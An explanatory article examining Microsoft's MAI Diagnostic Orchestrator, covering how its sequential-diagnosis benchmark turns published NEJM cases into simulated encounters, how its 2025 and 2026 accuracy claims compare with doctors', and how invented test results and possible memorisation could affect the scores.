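# Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator and the claim of a path to medical superintelligence

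## What Microsoft built and what it claimed

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO, or DxO) is a program that makes a general-purpose AI model work through a medical case roughly as a panel of doctors would. It asks the patient questions, orders tests, weighs the results and commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI, the division behind the company's consumer AI products such as Copilot, announced it on June 30, 2025. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that DxO had solved up to 85.5% of 304 hard published cases, against 20% for a group of experienced physicians. A revised study appeared in the journal *Science* on October 22, 2026, with newer AI models, a second set of cases from emergency departments, and doctors who could look things up. DxO scored 83% on the hard cases, while the doctors scored 36% with reference material and 22% without it.

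These figures all come from simulated encounters. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the encounters established nothing about patient outcomes.

### Diagnosis one step at a time

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training lets it answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT runs on such a model. Companies build these models for general use, so researchers need a benchmark to find out how much medicine a model has learned. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring them. One of the first in medicine was the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the country. According to King and Nori, AI took three years to reach near-perfect scores on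 it.

That would be more impressive if the exam did not leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard. A typical question gives the complaint, history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph, with the relevant facts already selected, and then offers a short list of answers. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint (a paper released ahead of peer review) published with the announcement, that such tests risk overstating what a model can do. A multiple-choice score would not reveal whether a model settles on an answer too early, orders tests indiscriminately or clings to its first idea.

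In a clinic, doctors learn the facts a few at a time, and many only by asking. In this process, called sequential diagnosis, the doctor keeps a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings, and picks the next question or test to shorten it. In King and Nori's example, a doctor seeing a patient with a cough and a fever orders blood tests and a chest X-ray before feeling confident about pneumonia. Earlier language models struggled both to deal with uncertainty and to draw up a differential, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), which covers a different study.

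Researchers were trying to get computers to diagnose this way long before language models existed. Nori and colleagues trace the effort back to 1968 and to programs that used probability theory to update the probabilities of possible diagnoses and choose what to find out next. Some of these programs reached expert level in a narrow area, such as kidney disease or pathology. They never spread widely, largely because experts had to supply detailed data on how each finding relates to each disease. A language model already contains a rough version of that knowledge, which is presumably why the problem seemed worth returning to.

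Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 clinicopathological conference cases (CPC cases), which are difficult teaching cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes in detail with the confirmed diagnosis. Other groups had already tried language models on CPC cases, but they gave the model the whole case up front and asked for a list of likely diagnoses. In SDBench, the doctor or AI being tested gets a few sentences and has to ask a language model that holds the case file for everything else. In one case, the test-taker is told at the start only that a 52-year-old man is in a hospital in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his chest imaging and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood.

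The journal selects these cases because they are hard and instructive, so a low score does not reflect badly on a doctor. This selection also means that none of the patients is healthy.

### A layer over other companies' models

DxO is an orchestrator rather than a medical model of Microsoft's own. It directs one or more calls to a language model through a fixed procedure and leaves the model unchanged. In the 2025 system, a single model plays five doctors with different jobs. For the headline results that model was OpenAI's o3, although the team did most of its development on another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. In 2026 the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article with interview material from the news site TechCrunch. Microsoft also ran DxO on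 models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek.

Fortune (2025) described the system as trained with the licensing exam, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* said it brings together models from several companies. Neither description matches the preprint, which involves no retraining and uses one model at a time for every role. King and Nori may have contributed to the second misreading, since they also wrote that orchestrating multiple language models will be critical for complex clinical work. Microsoft is developing a purpose-built medical model, but that is a separate project with the Mayo Clinic, which the company describes in Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. Сизов reported that the model is due for release in 2027.

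DxO's score when running on o3 partly reflects o3's own ability, since o3 solved 78.6% of the cases with only a short, plain prompt. And because DxO works with any sufficiently capable model, a new release from OpenAI or Google can change the result even if Microsoft leaves its own program the same.

The preprint lists 15 authors, all affiliated with Microsoft AI. When the announcement came out, the first author, Harsha Nori, headed AI for the division's health group, and Dominic King, who wrote the announcement with Nori, was the division's vice president for health. Mustafa Suleyman, another author, is chief executive of Microsoft AI. He co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind later acquired King's start-up, which made an app for managing clinical tasks, and Suleyman and King launched DeepMind Health together. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024, and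 King followed within months. The last-named author, Eric Horvitz, was publishing on computer diagnosis as early as 1984.

The same team designed the system, built the test and recruited the doctors for the comparison. This is common in AI research and isn't evidence that the team rigged the comparison. But it left many choices to people with an interest in the outcome, and several of those choices affected the results.

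### The wording of the 2025 announcement

The most widely repeated claim was King and Nori's statement that DxO correctly diagnoses up to 85% of the cases, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". In the next sentence, they add that it reaches the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians do. A reader would naturally assume that both claims describe the same system in the same configuration.

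DxO has several settings, which Nori and colleagues reported separately. The most accurate one runs several simulated panels on the same case and has a further panel choose the final answer. It reached 85.5% accuracy at an estimated $7,184 in tests and visits per case, more than twice the doctors' $2,963. A cheaper setting reached 79.9% for about $2,400. Of the two, only this one beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost, and it is the source of the "four times" in the preprint's abstract, which compares 80% with 20%. The results therefore support the claim that DxO was four times as accurate as the doctors at somewhat lower cost on this benchmark, but not that it reached 85% at lower cost than they did.

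King and Nori went further, writing that AI demonstrates clinical reasoning capabilities that, in many aspects, can "exceed those of any individual physician". They extend the claim to any physician by arguing that medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors must choose between breadth and depth, while a language model can have a good deal of both. The argument is reasonable, and Nori and colleagues make it too, but the experiment tested only 21 physicians, all of them generalists.

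The phrase "medical superintelligence" appears only in the title of Microsoft's 2025 announcement, which does not define it. Suleyman told *Wired* that Microsoft had taken "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", and Becker's Hospital Review reported the remark to hospital managers.

The rest of the announcement is much more careful than its title. King and Nori said the benchmark and the orchestrator were "research demonstrations only" and not approved for clinical use, and they presented AI as a complement to doctors. They acknowledged that nobody had yet tested DxO on common complaints. They also disclosed that the doctors had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, and defended this as "a fair comparison to raw human performance". The 2026 study revisited that restriction.

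### What changed in 2026

The paper appeared in *Science* almost sixteen months after the announcement. The same day, Microsoft AI published a companion post, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and this time the company defined the term. As Сизов relayed the definition, medical superintelligence must outperform the strongest human-led health systems across all stages of care, which is far more than beating individual doctors at diagnosis.

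The headline figures for the CPC cases are below. "Closed-book" doctors worked from memory, and "open-book" doctors could use search engines and reference material.

| Study and comparison | DxO | Doctors | DxO's score as a multiple of the doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, most accurate setting, closed-book doctors | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2025, cheaper setting, closed-book doctors | 79.9% | 19.9% | 4.0 |
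| 2026, closed-book doctors | 83.2% | 22.3% | 3.7 |
| 2026, open-book doctors | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 |

DxO's score was almost the same in both studies, but the doctors scored higher in the 2026 study, so the ratio of DxO's score to theirs fell from 4.3 to 2.3. Most of that fall came from letting the doctors look things up, which lowered the ratio from 3.7 to 2.3 within the 2026 study alone. Both of that study's ratios are correct, and news outlets differed in which they emphasized. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) has "more than twice as accurate" in its opening sentence. In South Korea, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, led with 3.7 times and gave the smaller multiple further down.

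For most purposes, the open-book figure is the better one to remember, because working doctors do look things up when a patient baffles them. But a multiple is an awkward way to compare the scores. When the doctors' score is low, a small change in it changes the multiple a lot. If the 2025 doctors had averaged 25% instead of 19.9%, "4.3 times" would have been 3.4. The doctors' score also limits how high the multiple can go, so even a system that got every case right would be only 2.8 times as accurate as doctors who score 36.1%. DxO's lead over the open-book doctors is 47 percentage points, which is still very large.

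The table's 2025 scores for DxO cover all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 newest. This difference probably did not favor the AI, because Nori and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the full set. The apparent decline from 85.5% in 2025 to 83.2% in 2026 does not show that the system got worse. The 2025 figure comes from the setting with several panels; a single panel without a spending limit scored 81.9% on o3. The 2026 figure appears to be for a single panel on GPT-5, because Сизов gives 78.9% for GPT-5 alone and a gain of about four points from DxO. On the newer GPT-5.5, DxO reached nearly 87%.

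### Questions for judging the claim

Whether these results are a step towards medical superintelligence depends on several narrower questions, most of them about how Microsoft set up the test.

- Does a published case still resemble a patient once a language model is handing out the facts on request? That model has to make up plausible results for any test that the original write-up does not mention.
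- What does the orchestrator do between the first question and the final diagnosis?
- Who decides that a diagnosis counts as correct, and where do the dollar figures come from?
- Were these the right doctors? Cases this hard usually go to specialists or to teams, and Microsoft compared DxO with neither.
- How much of the score belongs to DxO, and how much to the model underneath?
- Does the advantage hold for the patients who fill emergency departments and ordinary surgeries, most of whom do not have a disease worth writing up in a journal?
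- What happens with real patients? Microsoft has a study under way with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.
- How good would a system have to be, and at which parts of medicine, to deserve the word "superintelligence"?
- If such a system is achievable, would superintelligence that stays within medicine be a safer thing to build than general agents, AI systems that can plan and act on many kinds of task with little supervision?

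## Turning published cases into a step-by-step test

The doctors who write up a CPC case already know the diagnosis, and their article sets out the history, examination and tests that led to it. A test of sequential diagnosis has to hide nearly all of this and release it piece by piece. It also has to answer requests for information that isn't in the article, which turned out to be harder.

### From a journal article to a simulated encounter

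Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases that the journal published between 2017 and 2025. Taking them consecutively kept the team from picking cases that suited its system. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a rare tumor.

Each encounter opens with a summary of two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding beside a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. Some summaries contain more than a patient could report on arrival. For example, one describes a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and also mentions thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels, which her doctors had found by scanning her. A doctor meeting her in a clinic would probably think first of heart failure. SDBench provides the unusual scan findings at the start, so it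 does not test whether a doctor or an AI would have thought to order the scans.

From there, the test-taker can ask about the history or examination, order a test, or give a diagnosis. Orders have to be specific, so "CBC" (a complete blood count) is acceptable but "blood work" is not. Giving a diagnosis ends the encounter, with no second attempt. Another language model, the Judge, then scores the answer against the published diagnosis, and a separate program adds up the price of the tests.

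The doctors used a chat window and made one request at a time. The AI systems could send several together, and DxO could send up to five questions or three tests per turn. Nori and colleagues ran DxO on o3 with both single and batched requests on the 56 newest cases. It got 83.9% of them right each time, so batching didn't improve its accuracy. This comparison can't show whether the slower format tired the doctors, who made about 14 requests per case.

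### What the Gatekeeper reveals

All these requests go to the Gatekeeper, which is OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3. Its input includes the complete article and the final diagnosis. Doctors devised its rules, which are meant to release only what a clinician could learn from that particular question or test:

- It describes a scan only after the test-taker orders one.
- It releases a pathognomonic finding, meaning one that is enough by itself to establish a disease, only in response to the exact test that would show it.
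- It turns down vague or very broad requests.
- It does not interpret results, suggest diagnoses or offer hints.

Within these rules, the Gatekeeper is far more cooperative than most patients. When DxO asked the 63-year-old woman to describe her problems in her own words, the reply included "orthopnea requiring three pillows", using the medical term for breathlessness when lying flat. In another case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer, and the Gatekeeper said so as soon as DxO asked. A real patient might well have denied it. Nori and colleagues compare the exercise to extracting information from a medical record, and they call the Gatekeeper an "oracle" about the patient. They chose not to test bedside manner, which other researchers had studied with an AI system called AMIE.

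The test also presents everything as text. A doctor who orders a CT scan gets written findings, so someone else has already interpreted the image, and the same is true of the physical examination. This probably suits a language model better than it suits a doctor who is used to looking at the patient, although a generalist in a clinic would usually get a radiologist's written report too.

### Answering for tests that nobody ran

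In early trials, doctors and language models often asked for information that the article did not contain. The Gatekeeper originally replied "Not Available", which gave clues about the diagnosis. An article about a solved case mostly reports the tests that the treating doctors thought worth ordering, including whichever one settled the diagnosis. A test-taker who asked for an obscure antibody test and got a result could infer that the doctors had a reason to run it, while one who got "Not Available" could guess that the real investigation had gone another way. Nori and colleagues noticed this, and also found that the reply discouraged sensible lines of inquiry.

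They therefore changed the Gatekeeper to invent a result that fits the rest of the case and present it exactly as it would a real one. A single encounter can contain many invented results. In the preprint's transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case, 10 of the first 18 answers are labeled "synthetic", a label that a test-taker would not see.

Inventing results keeps missing ones from giving hints, but the Gatekeeper has the diagnosis in its input when it invents them. One of the ten was a normal blood level of an antibody called IgG4. DxO's leading hypothesis had been IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, but after that result it switched to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood-cell disorder. A patient with IgG4-related disease can have a normal level too, but a normal result is very useful to a test-taker if the true diagnosis is something else.

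Real test results carry information about the diagnosis, which is why doctors order tests, so the concern about invented results is whether they carry more information than the real ones would have. There is some reason to think they do, because Nori and colleagues describe the Gatekeeper as returning what the test would "likely" have found, and real tests sometimes return something unlikely.

Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the patients with some set of symptoms have a certain disease. A blood test detects it in 80% of those who have it and wrongly comes back positive in 10% of those who don't. Out of 100 patients, 16 of the 20 with the disease test positive, and so do 8 of the 80 without it. A third of the positive results are wrong, and four patients with the disease test negative. Now suppose that a Gatekeeper gives each patient the most likely result for their condition. Then all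 20 patients with the disease test positive and nobody else does. This makes diagnosis considerably easier, even though each result looks realistic on its own.

Nobody has published a measurement of how close the actual Gatekeeper comes to this. Nori and colleagues did ask a panel of doctors to check 508 of its responses, some real and some invented, for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests nobody had ordered, interpretation beyond the objective findings, and pathognomonic results offered too early. The doctors flagged eight as possible problems and, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

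This is fairly good evidence that open leaks are rare. If the 508 were a random sample and the reviewers missed nothing, the true rate is probably below about 0.6% of responses. At 14 requests per case, that would mean a leak in at most about one encounter in 12. But this kind of review can't rule out the subtler problem of a bias towards helpful results. A normal IgG4 level, for example, has none of the faults that the reviewers were looking for. Finding such a bias would require checking whether a large number of invented results mislead as often as real tests do. The team also gave a single total for real and invented responses, so it is unclear how many invented ones the doctors looked at.

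DxO and the doctors used the same Gatekeeper, so unusually clean results would raise both scores, but they would most help whoever requested the most information. With a plain prompt, o3 spent $7,850 per case on tests and visits, more than twice the doctors' total. Ordering more tests can't be the main reason for DxO's lead, because its cheaper setting beat the doctors while spending less. That setting may still have asked many questions, though, since questions cost very little under the benchmark's pricing. A language model might also be better than a doctor at picking up on how another language model writes up a disease. This is speculation, but worth testing, particularly since o3 and o4-mini come from the same company.

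The more likely effect is on the absolute scores. A figure such as 85.5% comes from a setting in which patients answer directly and tests may rarely mislead. The same system would probably do worse in a hospital for that reason alone.

Removing the diagnosis from the Gatekeeper's input would be informative but would not fully solve the problem. Without it, the Gatekeeper might generate a positive culture for the wrong bacterium and make the case impossible to solve. It could probably also infer the diagnosis from the rest of the article. If scores held up with the diagnosis removed, leakage would be much less of a concern. A fall would be harder to interpret, since it could come from either the loss of leaked hints or new contradictions in the case.

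### Cases that the models may have read

A language model could also do well on a published case through memorisation, meaning that the article was in its training data. The opening summaries make this a serious possibility. There are probably few published cases like that of the 52-year-old man in Argentina, so a model trained on the article might match the summary to it and give the diagnosis without needing the answers to its questions.

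The journal's paywall offers some protection, but Nori and colleagues accept that companies may have trained models on the cases anyway. They also barred the doctors from using search engines, partly because the original cases can be found online.

The developers' main safeguard was to hold out the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, and develop DxO on the other 248. They did not see the held-out cases or run any version of the system on them until they had settled the method. This guards against overfitting, in which a team adjusts a system until it suits the particular cases it is working with. The developers could have overfitted DxO by repeatedly rewording its instructions to fix failures on the same 248 cases.

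A model can't have memorised a case published after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. If it scores much better on cases published before the cutoff than on later ones, memorisation is a likely reason.

Nori and colleagues found that DxO did about as well on the 56 held-out cases as on the other 248, and kept its lead over the plain prompt on both. With o3, it diagnosed 47 of the 56 held-out cases correctly (83.9%), two points above its score for all 304. This is reassuring, especially about overfitting. But with only 56 cases, the margin of error runs from about 72% to 91%, so memorisation could have added several points to the score on the older cases without showing up in the comparison. The newer cases might also happen to be easier.

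The held-out cases are also not all later than the training cutoffs of the models tested. In a figure caption, Nori and colleagues call the cases "provably outside the training corpora", but in the main text they say only that the majority came out after the cutoffs. The main text is right, because the journal numbers its cases within each year, and the preprint lists the one from June 26, 2025 as that year's 18th. (King and Nori's announcement describes the cases as weekly, but the numbering works out to about three a month.) So at most 18 of the 56 cases can be from 2025, and at least 38 must be from 2024, going back to roughly the start of that year.

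OpenAI lists o3's training cutoff as the beginning of June 2024 and GPT-5's as the end of September 2024. At about three cases a month, roughly 40 of the 56 cases were published after o3's cutoff, but only about half were published after GPT-5's. GPT-5.5 is a 2026 model, so its training data very likely run past June 2025. If so, it could have trained on every case in the set.

박 reports that the 2026 result used 304 cases, the same number as in 2025, which suggests that the team did not add newer ones. If so, the date safeguard is about half as effective for GPT-5 as its name implies and probably does nothing for GPT-5.5. DxO scored about four points higher on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5, a difference of 11 or 12 cases. Either a better model or a few memorized articles could easily account for that.

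A held-out set also becomes a weaker test with use. The 56 cases were new to the developers in June 2025, but the team has known since then how DxO does on them. Any later change to the system could reflect that knowledge, even if nobody meant it to.

Memorisation is still not a good explanation for most of DxO's lead. The 2025 results on o3 count against it, and the lead over the doctors is far too large to come from a few remembered cases. The second set of cases in the 2026 study should also reduce the concern, since it comes from hospital records that researchers need permission to use, which are less likely than a famous journal's articles to be in training data. The doubt is mostly about comparisons between models whose scores differ by only a few points.

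The simplest remedy would be to keep testing on new cases. At the journal's publication rate, around 50 more will have appeared between the preprint and the *Science* paper, nearly as many as in the original held-out set. The team did run DxO on one new case, that of the 63-year-old woman, on the day the journal published it, when no model could have trained on the article, but used it as an illustration.

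### What outsiders can rerun

SDBench was not public when the preprint came out, though Microsoft was looking into releasing it. It became public with the *Science* paper. The evaluation code is now on the code-sharing site GitHub, and *SDBench*, the project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, explains how to run it. The cases come under three sets of terms.

| Cases | Access | What an outsider can do with them |
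|---|---|---|
| Five invented cases in the journal's style | Open, included with the code | Check that the program works; the team says not to report scores on them |
| Hospital records from a database called MIMIC | Credentials, training and a signed data agreement | Test a model on records closer in form to a hospital discharge summary |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | License from the journal | Test a model on the CPC cases |

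The release includes the instructions for the Gatekeeper and the Judge, along with a baseline agent for testing a model without an orchestrator. An outsider with a license from the journal can therefore check Microsoft's claims about how well GPT-5 or another model does by itself, and can test their own orchestrator on the same cases. The project page doesn't link to any code for DxO, so checking the headline claim would mean rebuilding DxO from its published description. If the rebuilt version scored lower, Microsoft could reasonably reply that it was not the same system. Repeating the comparison with doctors would be even harder, because it would take a new group of doctors and many hours of their time.

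Anyone citing a score from the benchmark also needs to know which cases it covers. Nori and colleagues now divide the cases into training, validation and test sets, and publish results on the validation and test sets combined. The 2025 headline figures for AI also mixed development cases with held-out ones. Combining the sets gives a larger sample and a steadier number, but only the result on the test set alone is a held-out score.

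The release makes it possible to settle some of the doubts about the Gatekeeper. A licensed researcher could remove the final diagnosis from the Gatekeeper's input and run the same models again. Or they could leave the diagnosis in and, for tests with known error rates, instruct the Gatekeeper to return misleading results about as often as the real tests do. Both experiments need only the baseline agent, so researchers don't have to wait for Microsoft to release DxO.

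## How the orchestrator works through a case

Nori and colleagues briefly describe DxO's procedure in their 2025 preprint and print a complete transcript of one case. According to Reuters, the version in *Science* also uses a simulated panel of clinical experts, though Microsoft may have changed some details since 2025.

### Five roles for one model

In each round, DxO makes a single language model discuss the case as five doctors with different jobs:

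- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a differential diagnosis of the three most likely conditions, ranked by probability, and revises it after each new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell the leading conditions apart.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the current favorite, by pointing out findings that don't fit it and proposing tests that could prove it wrong. This role is meant to counter anchoring, the habit of sticking with a first impression.
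- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist stays out of the discussion and checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

Each round of discussion has to end in one of three actions: asking up to five questions, ordering up to three tests, or giving a diagnosis. The panel uses the Gatekeeper's answers in the next round. It is supposed to give a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold, but Nori and colleagues do not state the threshold or explain how DxO measures certainty.

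When the model gives a diagnosis, DxO sends it a message that begins "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" The message includes instructions to check whether it has considered every relevant condition and whether another question or test could confirm its answer or rule it out, to prefer cheap and less invasive options, and not to repeat tests. The model can then investigate further or give its diagnosis again, which makes it final. The plain prompt the team gave o3 alone has no such step. The step might catch some hasty answers, but it could also lead the model to abandon a correct one, and the preprint has no figures on how often either happened.

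Members of a hospital panel know different things, but DxO's panel is one model with five sets of instructions, so if o3 has never learned about a disease, none of the five roles will suggest it. The roles can still help the model use what it has learned. A language model that has written down a plausible diagnosis will often keep pursuing it, and an instruction to argue the opposite case can interrupt that. Nori and colleagues believe this happened. When they read cases where DxO and o3 alone disagreed, they found that DxO often looked for evidence against its own hypothesis and changed course, while o3 alone seemed to anchor on its first impression.

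This is a plausible explanation, but the team did not test it directly. No published setting removes one role and keeps the rest, so the results don't establish whether the Challenger matters more than the Checklist, or whether a single instruction to reconsider would work as well as five doctors. It is also unclear how separate the roles are. In the transcript, remarks from three doctors appear as short lines within one message, which suggests that the model writes them all at once.

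### From instant answer to ensemble

Nori and colleagues ran DxO in five settings, which differ in what the panel may do and how much it may spend.

| Setting | Can ask questions | Can order tests | Tracks spending | Number of panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Answer | No | No | No | One |
| Question Only | Yes | No | No | One |
| Budgeted | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to a maximum | One |
| Unconstrained Budget | Yes | Yes | No | One |
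| Ensemble | Yes | Yes | No | Several, plus one to choose the final answer |

In the Instant Answer setting, the model has to diagnose the patient from the two or three sentences that open the case. In the Question Only setting, it can interview the patient and is charged for one visit.

The Budgeted setting adds a separate call to a language model, which estimates how much the panel has spent and what each proposed test would cost. The panel can then cancel tests after seeing the prices. With o3 as the underlying model and no spending limit, a single panel spent an average of $4,735 per case. One budget cut this to about $2,400 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. This is the cheaper setting that beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost. Tighter budgets lost more accuracy, so the published figure comes from one of the more favorable budgets tested, and the preprint does not state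 which spending limit produced it.

In the Ensemble setting, which produced the headline 85.5% result, the panels work independently and without a spending limit. Each test counts once toward the cost, however many panels order it. The cost was $7,184 per case, about one and a half times that of a single panel. Even two panels with no tests in common would have cost about $9,470, so the panels must have ordered many of the same tests.

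A real patient diagnosed by the ensemble would have to undergo every test that any of the panels ordered. When the published case has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper generates one, and Nori and colleagues do not say whether two panels that order the same missing test receive the same generated result. If each panel gets a new one, the ensemble effectively repeats the test but is charged for it only once.

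The extra computing is a minor expense in any of these settings. The team estimated that running the model costs about 15 cents per case, far less than a scan or a biopsy.

### When a test is worth its price

DxO's instructions draw on an older idea called the value of information. Roughly, a test is worth ordering if what the doctor might learn from it justifies its cost. Even a cheap test has no value for the diagnosis if its result could not change what the doctor does next.

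Suppose that a patient has one of three conditions, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A $100 test shows only whether the patient has the first condition, and a $2,000 test identifies the condition whichever it is. A doctor who goes straight to the expensive test always spends $2,000. A doctor who starts with the cheap one spends $100, and half the time that settles the matter. The other half of the time, the doctor has to spend another $2,000. The average cost of starting with the cheap test is therefore

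$100 + 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,100,

a saving of $900 per patient.

In general, if the cheap test costs *c*, the definitive test costs *d*, and the cheap test has a probability *p* of settling the case, then starting with the cheap test costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average. This is less than *d* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*d*. In the example, *c*/*d* is 5%, so the cheap test would be worth trying first even for a fairly unlikely condition, though it would save less. A $100 test for the third condition alone would settle only a fifth of the cases, and the average cost would be $1,700.

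If the cheap test rules out the first condition, the probabilities of the other two rise to 60% and 40%, because they keep the same ratio but must now add up to 100%. The doctor can then repeat the calculation with the new probabilities and the remaining tests. In mathematical form, sequential diagnosis is essentially this process repeated until no remaining test is worth its price.

The early diagnostic programs did this arithmetic explicitly. Nori and colleagues cite the 1968 work of G. Anthony Gorry and G. Octo Barnett, and Eric Horvitz, a co-author of the preprint, helped build several later systems, including Pathfinder. These Bayesian systems updated their probabilities with Bayes' rule. They then used decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to weigh the benefit of more information against the cost of getting it.

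DxO imitates this reasoning in words. The model's instructions are to update probabilities "in a Bayesian manner" and choose the tests that best separate the leading conditions, but the preprint describes no calculation for doing either. In the published transcript, the panel ranks three conditions without giving percentages and justifies its tests with words such as "cheap" and "decisive". The budget tracker estimates prices in dollars, but the transcript gives no numerical estimate of what a test is likely to reveal.

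According to 박, Microsoft describes the 2026 version as precisely quantifying the expected value and cost of tests to find the best diagnostic path. This could be a generous description of the method in the preprint. If the newer version does calculate expected values, that would be a substantial change, and it would matter to anyone trying to rebuild DxO.

Reasoning in words isn't necessarily worse. Most doctors don't multiply probabilities at the bedside, and a language model can respond to unexpected findings in diseases that the older programs couldn't handle because nobody had supplied the figures. But explicit probabilities are easier to check. If a program gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred diagnoses, researchers can count whether about 70 are right. With a ranked list, they can check only how often the top entry is correct, because the list doesn't show how much more likely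 that entry is than the next.

The value of information also helps explain an odd result in the preprint's appendix. In the invented example, the saving comes from seeing the cheap test's result before deciding whether to order the expensive one. A doctor who orders both at once spends $2,100, which is more than the expensive test costs alone. DxO can order up to three tests at a time, so it gives up some of this saving. When Nori and colleagues restricted it to one request at a time on the 56 held-out cases, its accuracy stayed the same, but its average cost fell by about a fifth, from $5,084 to $3,991.

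The researchers still used batches of tests for the main results, because clinicians who reviewed the setup thought batches were more realistic. Ordering tests together spares a patient repeated needles and waiting, and suits the way laboratories work. The dollar figures don't include these benefits.

### The woman with Erdheim-Chester disease

The transcript in the preprint covers the case of the 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. DxO asked 15 questions in three rounds and ordered six tests in two more. It correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease, in which abnormal cells called histiocytes build up in tissues around the body. Twelve of the Gatekeeper's 21 answers are labeled "synthetic".

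The first two rounds covered symptoms, medicines, habits and family history. The third included a question about any recent scans, and the answer was probably the most useful one of the interview. The Gatekeeper described real findings from two CT scans and an MRI scan, including thickened soft tissue around both kidneys and the aorta, and a bulky pancreas. The Gatekeeper is supposed to withhold imaging until someone orders it, but DxO got the results of three scans by asking about them, which shows how a well-chosen question can replace several expensive tests. A real doctor could have found the results in the patient's records, so getting them this way isn't unreasonable.

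After the interview, the panel ranked IgG4-related disease first, Erdheim-Chester disease second and lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system's cells, third. IgG4-related disease was a sensible first choice, since it can cause both the thickened tissue and an enlarged pancreas. The panel called a blood test for IgG4 "decisive". As Test-Chooser, the model added two sets of routine blood tests that could use the same sample. As Challenger, it noted that signs of disease in the bones would favor Erdheim-Chester, but that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper. As Stewardship, it approved the order.

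After the Gatekeeper's invented normal result, the panel ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first, lymphoma second and IgG4-related disease third.

The transcript gives no probabilities, so we can't tell how large the change was, but made-up numbers give some idea. Suppose the three conditions started at 50%, 30% and 20%, as in the earlier example. Suppose IgG4 is normal in 30% of patients with IgG4-related disease and in 90% of patients with either of the other two. Bayes' rule multiplies each condition's starting probability by the chance of a normal result in patients with that condition, then scales the products to add up to 100%.

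| Condition | Before the test | Chance of a normal result | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgG4-related disease | 50% | 30% | 0.15 | 25% |
| Erdheim-Chester disease | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 45% |
| Lymphoma | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 30% |

With these numbers, the calculation ranks the conditions in the same order as the panel did. It also leaves IgG4-related disease with a one-in-four chance, which is hard to reconcile with calling the test decisive. Different assumptions would give a different result, and the panel may not have treated the test as decisive, since it went on to investigate further.

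The IgG4 level is the most likely reason for the switch, because the panel had singled out that test beforehand. But it may not have been the only reason. The other results in that round were real, and two showed marked inflammation, which is somewhat more typical of Erdheim-Chester disease than of IgG4-related disease.

In the last round, the panel ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidneys or aorta, X-rays of the leg bones, and a test of the biopsied tissue for a BRAF gene mutation. It wrote in advance that "foamy" histiocytes with the protein marker CD68 but not CD1a would prove Erdheim-Chester disease. The Gatekeeper had also invented the biopsy report, which described exactly these cells.

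The findings that mattered most came from a mixture of sources:

| Finding | Source | Bearing on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Thickened tissue around the kidneys and aorta | Published case | Fits Erdheim-Chester or IgG4-related disease |
| Central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that causes heavy urination | Labeled synthetic | Well known in Erdheim-Chester disease, possible in IgG4-related disease |
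| Normal IgG4 level | Invented | Counts against IgG4-related disease |
| Raised markers of inflammation | Published case | Counts slightly against IgG4-related disease |
| Foamy histiocytes with CD68 and without CD1a | Invented | Met the panel's own standard of proof for Erdheim-Chester disease |
| Symmetrical hardening of the leg bones | Invented | Typical of Erdheim-Chester disease |
| BRAF mutation | Published case | Common in Erdheim-Chester disease, but also found in other diseases |

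The entry for diabetes insipidus needs some caution because the "synthetic" label applies to a whole answer, which can include real facts. One synthetic answer, for example, repeats the two-month history of dry mouth that a real answer had already given. The diagnosis of diabetes insipidus could also have come from the article, particularly since the patient's thirst and heavy urination were real.

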